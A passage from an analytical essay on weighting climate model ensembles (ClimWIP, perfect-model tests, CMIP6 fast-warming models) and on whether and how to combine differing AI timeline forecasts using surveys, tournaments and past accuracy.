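Brunner and colleagues used this test to set σ_D. They chose the smallest value, and therefore the strongest weighting, at which 80% of the stand-in truths fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted projections. A smaller value would make the projections overconfident, with too many truths falling outside that range.

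They also used the test to choose how much the temperature trend should count. Giving half the influence to the trend and half to the other four features offered the best balance between typical improvement and protection against bad cases. The recent trend has the strongest link to future warming of the five features, but it is also noisy. Repeated runs of one model can differ in their trends about as much as different models do, so a model could gain or lose a lot of weight by chance if only the trend counted.

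Brunner and colleagues then ran a second test on models they had not used to tune the method. They used 27 older CMIP5 models as the stand-in truths and the CMIP6 models as the ensemble, leaving each older model's direct successors out of the ensemble. Compared with equal weights, the weights improved a standard score for whole distributions by about 17% on average, but they made the projections worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%.

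For the end of the century, weighting performed worst when MIROC-ESM was the stand-in truth. The weights based on its simulated past favoured models that warm slowly, which lowered the projection, but MIROC-ESM itself warmed more than the unweighted average. Weighting often helped most when the stand-in truth was far from the ensemble average. Brunner and colleagues warn against tuning a method to such cases because they expect the real climate to be closer to the middle.

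The second test is closer to an out-of-sample test than the first, but CMIP5 and CMIP6 models still share ancestors. Sanderson and colleagues therefore removed every close neighbour of the model that stood in for the truth. Otherwise, those neighbours would get high weights for matching that model's past and would then predict its future well because they are similar to it. Their success would not show how well they would predict the real climate.

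### Arctic ice and US temperatures

Knutti and colleagues used Arctic sea ice as an example of a question where models should not count equally. They weighted models by their agreement with observations and their independence, and used a perfect-model test to check whether the result was reliable. The weighted projections had a smaller spread than the unweighted ones and showed faster ice loss. Sea ice suits this approach because a model's errors in simulating the present directly affect its projections. A model that is too cold today can start with too much ice and take too long to lose it. Absolute temperature therefore matters for the Arctic, although Brunner and colleagues left it out when weighting models for global warming.

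The results for temperature are less dramatic. Sanderson and colleagues produced a single set of weights for the fourth US National Climate Assessment, based on twelve climate variables over the contiguous United States and most of Canada. They then varied the strength of the skill weighting, measured relative to the best model's distance from the observations. The table shows projected global warming between 1980–2000 and 2080–2100 under very high emissions.

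| Skill setting | Share of models with 90% of the weight | Projected warming |
|---|---|---|
| No skill weighting | – | 3.9°C |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.7°C |
| 0.4 | 40% | 3.45°C |
| 0.1 | 5% (two models) | 4.1°C |

As the weighting gets stronger, the projection first falls and then rises above its starting point, because it comes to depend almost entirely on the top two models. Someone who wanted a particular answer could move the projection a long way towards it by adjusting this one setting.

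Sanderson and colleagues used three criteria to choose the skill-weighting parameter, and each gave a different value. The weighted average matched the present climate best at about 0.4. In a perfect-model test, it predicted future temperature and rainfall best at about 0.7, with an error 9 to 10% smaller than without skill weighting. Below 0.8, the range of projections became more likely to miss the truth. They chose 0.8 because the report had a wide readership and they considered any risk of an overconfident range unacceptable.

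This cautious setting changed the results only a little, partly because the better CMIP5 models also tended to have more near-copies in the archive. Skill weighting therefore raised their influence, and independence weighting lowered it again. Sanderson and colleagues observe that the unweighted ensemble was already weighted by skill to some degree, because centres had copied good models. Centres will not necessarily keep doing so.

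### The fast-warming models in CMIP6

Weighting became more important when several CMIP6 models projected much more warming than most older ones. Brunner and colleagues applied ClimWIP to 33 of the new models, with these results for warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100:

| | Very high emissions | Strong emission cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 4.1°C | 1.2°C |
| Weighted average | 3.7°C | 1.0°C |
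| Weighted likely range | 3.1–4.6°C | 0.7–1.4°C |
| Reduction in the width of the likely range | about 13% | 24% |

Under very high emissions, weighting narrows the likely range (the middle 66% of the distribution) from about 1.7°C to 1.5°C. Nearly all of the narrowing is at the upper end, because the fastest-warming models fit the observations poorly. The best model, GFDL-ESM4, received about four times the weight it would have under equal weighting, while the three worst each received less than a twentieth of that equal weight.

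One of those three, the Canadian model CanESM5, also shows why it matters whether runs or models are weighted equally. It supplied 50 of the 129 runs in the data, so equal weight per run would have given it 39% of the total. Equal weight per model would have given it 3%, and ClimWIP gave it about 0.1%.

Part of the high warming also comes from counting related models separately. Merrifield and colleagues sorted the models into families with similar output and checked the families against what was known about the models' origins. They then weighted each family equally, instead of each run. This lowered CMIP6's median equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles, by 0.43°C and brought the ensemble closer to CMIP5. The correction didn't require any judgement about which models were good. It lowered the median because the high-sensitivity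 models had more related models and more runs in the ensemble.

For global temperature, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) combined projections from the same CMIP6 models with constraints from observed warming and its own assessment of climate sensitivity, rather than using the models' raw range. The sensitivity assessment drew on several kinds of evidence and gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Models outside that range therefore had little influence on the headline temperatures, although the IPCC never published a weight for each model. For many other quantities, such as regional rainfall, it had no equally robust way to correct the projections.

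ClimWIP's results agree fairly well with this broader kind of evidence. Brunner and colleagues also weighted the models' transient climate response, the warming reached when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. The weights narrowed its likely range from 1.6–2.5°C to 1.6–2.2°C. Sherwood and colleagues combined several lines of evidence and got 1.5–2.2°C. Both results depend partly on the same record of past warming, so their agreement is encouraging but not fully independent confirmation.

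### The cost of wrong weights

*Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (Weigel, Knutti and colleagues, 2010) argues that weights which do not reflect the models' true skill can lose more information than ideal weights would gain, so equal weighting may be safer.

The earlier formula for two unbiased forecasts shows how this can happen, since the added error grows with the square of the distance from the best weight. Suppose an analyst knows how unequal the weights should be but confuses the better model with the worse one. These weights are twice as far from the best ones as equal weights are, so the added error is four times as large. Compared with equal weights, getting the order wrong increases the error by three times as much as getting it right reduces it. Unequal weights therefore reduce the error on average only if the analyst picks the better model more than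 75% of the time.

The threshold is lower if the analyst moves only halfway from equal weights to the supposed best ones. Being right 62.5% of the time is then enough, and half the adjustment still brings three quarters of the possible gain. This is a good argument for the kind of mild setting that Sanderson and colleagues chose, even for an analyst who is fairly confident about which models are better.

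Scientists can test weights properly in seasonal forecasting. Weigel reports in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* that performance weights can improve seasonal forecasts if there is enough training data, such as re-run forecasts of past seasons. Climate projections for the end of the century have no such record. The main substitute is the perfect-model test, and in Brunner and colleagues' version the weights helped in about 85% of cases. This reasonably answers Weigel and colleagues as long as the real climate behaves like another climate model.

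### Why a good fit to the past may mislead

A model can reproduce the past without predicting the future well. One sign of this is that, in Sanderson and colleagues' tests, the weights that best matched the present were too strong for predicting the future. Another is that, in the case of MIROC-ESM, weighting by past performance favoured the wrong models.

*Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2010) raises the concern that scientists use the same datasets to develop models, evaluate them and then weight them. A model adjusted to match the temperature record will score well on that record, whether or not it responds correctly to more carbon dioxide. The classical model for weighting experts avoids this problem by asking questions whose answers the experts do not know, but there is no equivalent for a climate model whose developers have worked with the observations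 for years.

Defenders of weighting reply that scientists should choose several features, each with a physical connection to the target. It is harder to adjust a model to match five detailed maps than a single global trend. But the choice of features can still change the result. When Sanderson and colleagues based weights on all twelve variables, the projected rainfall over the United States hardly changed. When they used rainfall alone, the projection of a wetter north and north-east became much clearer, and the west coast showed more drying. They thought such targeted weights were promising, but found them more sensitive to the region chosen for the comparison.

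The truth may also lie outside the range of all the models. If every model lacks the same physical process, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and reweighting them can't move the average far enough. A perfect-model test can't fully reveal this problem, because it always uses a climate model as the truth. It can show how well the method works when the truth resembles an unusual model, but not when the truth depends on a process that every model omits.

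Climate scientists can partly protect against this problem by comparing the weighted result with evidence that does not depend on the same models, as the IPCC did with climate sensitivity, and by avoiding settings that make the range very narrow. The remaining risk also affects equal weights, since they use the same models. It therefore justifies reporting wider uncertainty, but not preferring one set of weights over another.

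### Weighting each model or the whole ensemble

ClimWIP scores each model separately. Other methods weight the models so that their combination best reproduces the observations. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, preprint, June 2026) compares the two approaches, calling the first individual performance weighting and the second ensemble performance weighting. The distinction resembles the one between weights that measure each source's accuracy and weights chosen to minimise the error of the combination.

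In one of their examples, the first model reproduces the observed temperatures perfectly in the Eastern Hemisphere and has random errors in the Western Hemisphere. The second model has the same errors in the Eastern Hemisphere and is perfect in the Western. The two models are equally accurate overall, so each should get half the weight. Grusdt and colleagues then added more and more copies of the second model.

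Under individual weighting, every copy counted as another model of the same quality. With ten copies of the second model, the first model's weight fell to 1/11, or 9%. Under ensemble weighting, it stayed at about half, because adding another copy of the second model did not improve the combination. The same happened with random errors spread over the whole world and with the output of two real CMIP6 models.

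Grusdt and colleagues conclude that ensemble weighting makes separate independence weights unnecessary. This is an advantage because nobody has to decide how similar two models must be to count as related. But ClimWIP can also handle the example, because its independence term would divide the second model's weight among the ten copies and leave the first model with half the total weight. Grusdt and colleagues acknowledge that individual weighting can include such a correction. Neither approach can distinguish models that agree because they share code from models that agree because different representations of the physics lead to the same answer.

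They also found that the way an analyst combines several kinds of observation affects both the weights and the error. In an example with two models, the first was much better on temperature and the second slightly better on air pressure. Fitting weights to both at once gave the first model 79% of the weight. Fitting separate weights for temperature and pressure, then averaging them, gave it 60% and produced a larger total error, because averaging gave a small advantage on pressure the same importance as a large one on temperature.

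### Uncertainty that shrinks by itself

Grusdt and colleagues show that ensemble weighting has a serious weakness. It uses weighted averages of the models, which always vary less than the models themselves. Suppose one model projects 3°C of warming and another projects 5°C. If the plausible weights run from 30% to 70%, the averages run only from 3.6°C to 4.4°C. This range is less than half as wide as the original and excludes both models' projections, even though no observations were used to narrow it.

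How much the range shrinks depends on the prior, which here is the analyst's starting view about which sets of weights are plausible. With many models, almost all possible sets of weights are fairly close to equal weights, so a prior that treats every set as equally likely favours near-equal weighting. For 38 models, the weighted averages under this prior have a standard deviation only about 16% of that between the models. Grusdt and colleagues prefer a prior that more often concentrates the weight on a few models, which raises the figure to about 71%. Both priors give every model the same expected weight of 1/38.

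They tested the priors on 38 CMIP6 models, weighting the models to match Sherwood and colleagues' estimate of climate sensitivity. With the seemingly neutral prior, the projected range of warming was extremely narrow and almost identical before and after they applied the estimate, so the estimate contributed almost nothing to that precision. With their preferred prior, the estimate lowered the projected warming, but the prior alone had already narrowed the range by about a quarter on average.

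Anyone who reports that weighting has reduced uncertainty should therefore show how much of the reduction came from the data. Grusdt and colleagues recommend publishing the projection from the prior weights next to the final one. The narrower ranges in Brunner and colleagues' study don't come from averaging the models' projections, because ClimWIP weights the projections as a distribution.

Past data provide little support for Grusdt and colleagues' weights. For 1950 to 2014, the typical error in global temperature was nearly the same with and without the weights. They had expected this, because climate sensitivity affects long-term warming much more than the warming so far. The observed record therefore can't confirm that the weights improve projections for 2100.

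### Which parts follow a rule

Anyone can repeat the ClimWIP calculation. The code is public, and ESMValTool's *Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance (ClimWIP)*, the guide to an open-source version, includes a recipe that closely reproduces Brunner and colleagues' weights. People still have to decide what goes into the calculation:

| Step | What follows a rule | What people decide |
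|---|---|---|
| Choose the models | The software processes every model on the list | Which models and runs to include |
| Measure performance | It calculates the distances from observations | Which climate features, years and observations to use, and how much each feature counts |
| Measure independence | It calculates the distances between models | Which features identify a model's relatives |
| Set the strength, σ_D | A perfect-model test finds the strongest acceptable setting | How often the truth may fall outside the range |
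| Set the similarity scale, σ_S | Repeated runs of one model provide a reference | What counts as a close enough relative |
| Compute the weights | The formula gives one answer | Nothing further |

Some of these decisions are easier to check than others. If a scientist chooses a feature that has nothing to do with the target, the perfect-model test may fail. ESMValTool's guidance is to treat a failure as a sign that the features are irrelevant or that there are too few models, and to use more than 20. The software will not select a value of σ_D after a failed test, but the user can still enter one by hand, although a warning advises against it. A reader who sees only the final weights would not know that the value had been entered this way.

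The guide also warns against using independence weights alone. A model that differs from all the others would get a high weight whether it is original or just wrong, and only comparison with observations can show which it is.

Brunner and colleagues chose the mix of features and the strength of the weighting using model output in place of real observations, and only then calculated weights from the real observations. This order made it harder to adjust the settings to get a preferred amount of warming. Some temptation remained, because earlier studies had already found that the recent temperature trend counts against the fast-warming models, and the trend makes up half of the performance score.

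## The case for not combining the forecasts

Climate scientists can weight their models because all the models project the same quantities, such as global temperature at the end of the century, for the same emissions. Published AI forecasts rarely predict exactly the same thing. Partly for this reason, Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers try to understand the models of technological change behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as data points. On this view, some forecasts should be listed side by side in a table, because no choice of weights would make their average useful.

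### Four forecasts of four events

Several well-known forecasts were current in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a panel that answers questions about AI every month. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the survey's dates and methods. The table also includes Metaculus and the AI Futures Project.

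| Source | Target | Condition | When asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists: a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
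| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Metaculus | AGI by the platform's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | None | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | None | Early 2026 | Mid-2028 |

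The average of the experts' median of 2050 and the three medians below the superforecasters' is 2038. Nobody could check a forecast of 2038, because it doesn't refer to any one event. The four medians are for different events, so they could all be exactly right. Software engineering is one of the tasks in the survey's definition, so Kokotajlo's milestone should come before the survey's. If Kokotajlo's milestone came in 2028, a system met Metaculus's criteria in 2033, and the other two events followed in 2042 and 2050, every median would be right even though none of the events happened in 2038.

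The experts' median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Their unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. They also give a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, or 60% without it, so their unconditional median is about 2057. These calculations treat the panel's separate medians as if one person had given them all. A footnote in the same post also describes the target slightly differently, as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

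The forecasts also differ in age. The survey's respondents answered sixteen months before the panel did, and the survey's median had moved from 2047 to 2042 between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. The AI Futures Project revises its dates more often. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update, from November 2026, that has yet another target. Its title dates the "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, to 2027.

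Sarma and colleagues sort the targets into three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations deploy it widely, and it measurably changes society. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after it first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

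A forecaster can date the stages of AI progress separately. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge work less than ten years later. Adding the medians puts the second event at about 2044, though medians don't add exactly. A reader can compare either date with other forecasts of the same stage, but the midpoint, 2039, has no use.

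### The 56-year gap in one survey

The choice of target can matter a lot, even when the same organisation asks the questions. In its survey, AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when labour will be fully automated, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, the median was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Using 2098 instead of 2042 would move the earlier four-way average from 2038 to 2052.

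The order of these dates is strange, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. No individual respondent need have been inconsistent, since the two questions went to different people, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. But AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* notes that the answers always differ widely. The gap was more than a century in 2022 and 69 years in the 2023 round, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the latest round don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording contribute to it.

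One possible explanation is that respondents think about adoption when they read about occupations. Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey defines it only by what machines "could" do. If specialists writing about the survey can read the question that way, respondents with a few minutes to answer it probably can too.

This is a good reason not to average 2042 and 2098 into 2070, but it also casts doubt on each date separately. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so 2042 is not a firm estimate even of its stated target. Listing the two medians side by side lets readers see this problem but doesn't fix it.

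### What a pooled median can hide

Suppose that two sources do forecast the same event, and that they disagree sharply:

| Arrival | Source A | Source B | Equal-weight linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 90% | 8% | 49% |
| 2037–2056 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2057–2076 | 4% | 80% | 42% |
| Later or never | 2% | 8% | 5% |

If each source spreads its probability evenly within each period, the pool's median is 2041, yet both sources assign a very low probability to arrival in the two decades around that date. The median is also very sensitive to the weights, falling to 2036 with 55% of the weight on A and rising to 2057 with 45%. To justify choosing between those two dates, an analyst would have to justify a difference of ten percentage points in the weights.

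Even the full pooled distribution doesn't show who believes what. Supporters of pooling can fairly blame the median for hiding the two humps, which are still visible in the full curve. But the curve would be identical if A and B had both given 49%, 4%, 42% and 5%. Two people who are each torn between early and late arrival may have nothing more to tell each other, whereas if one is confident of early arrival and the other of late arrival, at least one of them is making a serious mistake, and it's worth finding out what they disagree about.

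For equally weighted forecasts, the pool's variance splits into these two components:

variance of the pool = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the halves are exactly equal, the pooled forecast's standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. A reader who sees only the pooled forecast might think that every expert is that unsure. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

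Discussion doesn't always resolve such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues point out that in the 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

Agreement can also be misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, but forecasters had very different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to greatly increase companies' revenues without any increase in staff. A table of medians would hide these differences just as an average would, which is a reason to publish forecasters' reasoning alongside their separate forecasts.

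### Sets of probabilities

Even when the forecasts have the same target and nobody hides the disagreement, a weight of 0.3 implies more precision than the evidence can support. Sarma and colleagues argue that nobody knows whether AI researchers' knowledge of AI or superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting matters more for predicting AGI, and that "there is no empirical basis for weighting them".

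Someone who accepts this can use the set of all probabilities that are reasonable given the evidence, instead of a single probability. An action is clearly right if it is the best choice under every probability in the set, and clearly wrong if it is never the best choice. If it is best under some of the probabilities but not others, the evidence doesn't settle whether to take it.

Eight staff members' weights for Epoch AI's five models give probabilities of transformative AI by 2050 that range from 16% to 41%. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if transformative AI arrives by 2050. It is worth buying if the probability is above 10%. Every staff member's weights support buying it, so they don't need to agree on the weights. If the precaution costs $20 million, the threshold rises to 20%, and some staff members' weights support buying it while others'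 don't.

That leaves the question of how wide the set should be. Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg, three philosophers, address it in *Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles* (2021). They adapt what decision theorists call the confidence approach, which has roughly four steps:

1. The decision-maker arranges the probabilities in nested sets. A narrow set makes a strong claim that may well be wrong, while a wider set makes a weaker claim that deserves more confidence.
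2. They judge how much is at stake.
3. They pick the narrowest set that provides enough confidence for those stakes.
4. They apply a decision rule to that set, for example by choosing the option with the best worst case.

Their main example is hurricane insurance. Insurers set prices using an ensemble of models that give different estimates of how often hurricanes will strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best-supported models put the yearly chance of a destructive hurricane at 3% to 3.5%, while the full ensemble ranges from 2% to 5%. For a single policy that pays out $100,000, the insurer can use the narrower range and charge about $3,500 before expenses, since a mistake would cost little. A contract that pays out $100 million might bankrupt the insurer, so it needs more confidence in its estimate. It therefore uses the wider range and, if it is cautious, charges $5 million.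 The price per dollar of cover rises by more than 40%, although the evidence about hurricanes is the same.

The approach replaces precise weights with coarser judgements. Putting a model in the top group is easier to defend than giving it a weight of 0.37, but someone must still decide which models belong in the narrow set, how much confidence a given decision requires, and what rule to use when the set doesn't settle the decision. Even a wide set can cover too small a range of forecasts. No weighting of Epoch AI's models can give more than 47%, and three of its five judgement-based forecasts are higher than that.

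### Planning across scenarios

Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend that planners put less effort into probabilities altogether. They compare AGI with a crisis over Taiwan, for which defence planners prepare without first agreeing on how likely it is. They group expert views into three types:

- Scaling maximalists expect more computing power, with help from AI in doing the research, to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.
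- Paradigm shift advocates think that current methods need major new ideas. Some of them expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical in the 2050s or later.
- Economic skeptics may accept early dates for the technology, but expect the economy to change slowly, in the 2040s or later.

Each type of forecast depends on claims that people can check as evidence arrives. If training runs costing $10 billion or more produce systems that cope well with unfamiliar problems, the maximalists gain support. If AI takes over a rapidly growing share of AI research, very fast progress becomes more plausible. Averaging the dates would discard this information about which evidence to watch for.

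The advice is to begin with measures that are useful in every scenario, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Other measures depend on the timeline, so planners should state which one they assume. A wait-and-see policy on jobs, for example, makes sense only if change is slow. Sarma and colleagues admit that the shortest timelines may not leave time to watch the evidence and adjust.

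They also state that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting of their review, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The team found and corrected false citations and factual errors in the drafts. The drafting doesn't weaken the planning advice, because readers can assess the reasoning themselves. The three types call for more caution because they come from a synthesis of the literature, not from data on how forecasters' views cluster, and the language models may have repeated the divisions that people most often write about.

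### When someone needs a single number

The strongest objection to leaving the forecasts uncombined is that many decisions require one probability. An insurer has to quote one price, and a ministry has to set one budget. Even a cautious rule implies weights. The insurer that charges $5 million acts as if the most pessimistic hurricane model were certainly right, which gives that model a weight of one and the rest zero.

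An organisation without a common probability can also waste money. Suppose one department pays $40 million to prevent a $100 million loss that would occur if AGI arrived by 2040, while another turns down a $15 million precaution against an equal loss under the same condition. Buying the second precaution instead of the first would have given the organisation the same protection for $25 million less, whatever the true probability of AGI by 2040. An agreed probability, even a poor one, would have prevented this waste.

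Defenders of weighting add that planners who refuse to set weights will end up using unstated ones. Sarma and colleagues do something like this. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific predicted dates as a weak one. They mention a long stagnation in AI but don't develop it as a scenario, and they advise that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. These choices may be sensible, but they affect which futures a planner prepares for, and because the weights are unstated, nobody can recalculate the plan with different ones.

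The objection is too strong if it means that every decision implies a precise probability. Someone who buys a $10 million precaution against a $100 million loss acts as if the probability of the loss were above 10%, but they might believe it is 15% or 60%.

Some combination is unavoidable, so the dispute is about which differences are worth keeping visible. Each survey median in the table already combines many people's answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts first fit a curve to each person's few answers and then aggregate the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Without aggregation, readers would have to compare 1,580 separate timelines.

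When forecasts have different targets, the critics are right that they shouldn't be combined, and better weights won't help. An analyst first has to convert the forecasts to a common target, either by asking every source about the same event or by estimating the delay between one event and the next. In the 2026 table, only the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters can be combined as they are, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. Their medians are only three years apart, so the choice of weights would barely change the result.

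When the sources forecast the same thing, the need for weights depends on the decision. Epoch AI's models all give probabilities above 5% and none above 60%, so a planner who would take a precaution above either threshold can report the forecasts separately and still decide. With a threshold of 20%, some of the forecasts fall above it and others below, and the answer depends mainly on how much weight biological anchors should have. An agency might postpone the decision to investigate that model, but if it can't wait, it should write down the weight it is using.

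## Whether past accuracy can set weights for AI forecasts

An agency that has to write down a weight would probably rather base it on a record of accuracy than on its own opinion. Supporters of performance weights expect such a record to show which sources deserve more trust, while supporters of equal weights doubt that it will. Enough forecasts about AI have now come due to test this, at least over a few years.

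### The 2022 tournament

The most direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*) answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

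Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The test therefore distinguished participants from the public, but not superforecasters from these experts.

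Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining the forecasts therefore helped far more than picking the best group would have.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change algorithm, but there was no sign that it beat the trend algorithm. The institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. An analyst who weighted every source by its performance, including the algorithms, would have given more weight to the trend algorithm than to a typical participant. But extending a trend can give a date for general AI only after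 someone chooses which trend to extend and what level counts as general AI.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. They did not: the correlations between short-run accuracy and the various risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero. This matters for weighting because of a simple identity. For n forecasts,

weighted average − plain average = n × covariance of the weights and the forecasts

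If the weights are unrelated to the forecasts, weighting does not change the average. Suppose two accurate forecasters get weights of 0.4 each and two inaccurate ones get 0.1 each, and in both pairs one person says 1% and the other says 20%. The weighted and unweighted averages are both 10.5%.

Those correlations compare short-run accuracy with long-run forecasts, not with long-run accuracy, which nobody knows yet. In the example, one of the two accurate forecasters may be right about 2100, but their scores don't show which. Scores based on at most 38 questions also include a good deal of luck, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero. The data support little beyond the institute's own conclusion that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term views are credible.

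### Four AI results and the weights they imply

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
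|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| All four, if independent | 0.20% | 0.0031% | 65 |

Bayes' theorem turns these figures into weights, as in Davidson's model. If the four outcomes were independent, an analyst who started with equal weights should now give the experts 65 times as much weight as the superforecasters.

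The four results probably weren't independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, and two of them are tests of mathematics. A forecaster who misjudged that speed would have been wrong on all four for the same reason. If the results amount to a single surprise measured four times, the right ratio is that of a typical row, about 2.8 to 1 (the geometric mean of the four).

An analyst can also choose something in between. In the next table, the four results count as one, two, three or four independent surprises. The last column combines the groups' forecasts on another tournament question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that general AI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

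| Independent surprises | Experts to superforecasters | Experts' weight | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1 to 1 | 50% | 5.0% |
| One | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 6.9% |
| Two | 8 to 1 | 89% | 8.1% |
| Three | 23 to 1 | 96% | 8.7% |
| Four | 65 to 1 | 98% | 8.9% |

Counting one surprise raises the combined forecast by about two percentage points, and counting four raises it by about two more. Nobody can calculate the right row from four outcomes, so the choice between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1 is a judgement, even though the rest of the table follows a rule.

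The percentages are also group averages, which can hide large differences between individuals. Suppose a tenth of a group had given each of the four outcomes 80% and everyone else had given each of them 2%. The group's average would be 9.8%, almost exactly the superforecasters' actual average of 9.7%. Multiplying the averages gives all four outcomes a joint probability of about 0.009%. But if each person's figures are multiplied first and the results are then averaged, the joint probability is about 4%, far above the experts' 0.20%. With data on individuals, an analyst would give most weight to that well-informed tenth, whichever group they belonged to.

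The weights also depend on which of the 38 questions are scored. Using only the four AI questions to judge AI forecasters is reasonable, since the scored questions should resemble the target, but weights based on two climate questions would favour the superforecasters instead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

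In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have known something about language models that the superforecasters missed. Or specialists may generally overestimate how fast their own subject will advance, and AI happened to advance quickly. If the second explanation is right, the experts' lead is weak evidence of how they will do when AI progress next slows. We can't tell which explanation is right from four outcomes in one period of fast progress.

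### Scores since the tournament

Experts also underestimated progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has a shorter record. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

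The forecast was too low, since the question can no longer resolve below 33%, and it appears to have missed by four or five years. But this miss is weak evidence for setting a weight. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems. The panel's superforecasters also disagreed, with a quarter of them expecting at least 60% by 2030, so a single weight for superforecasters would again mix people with very different records.

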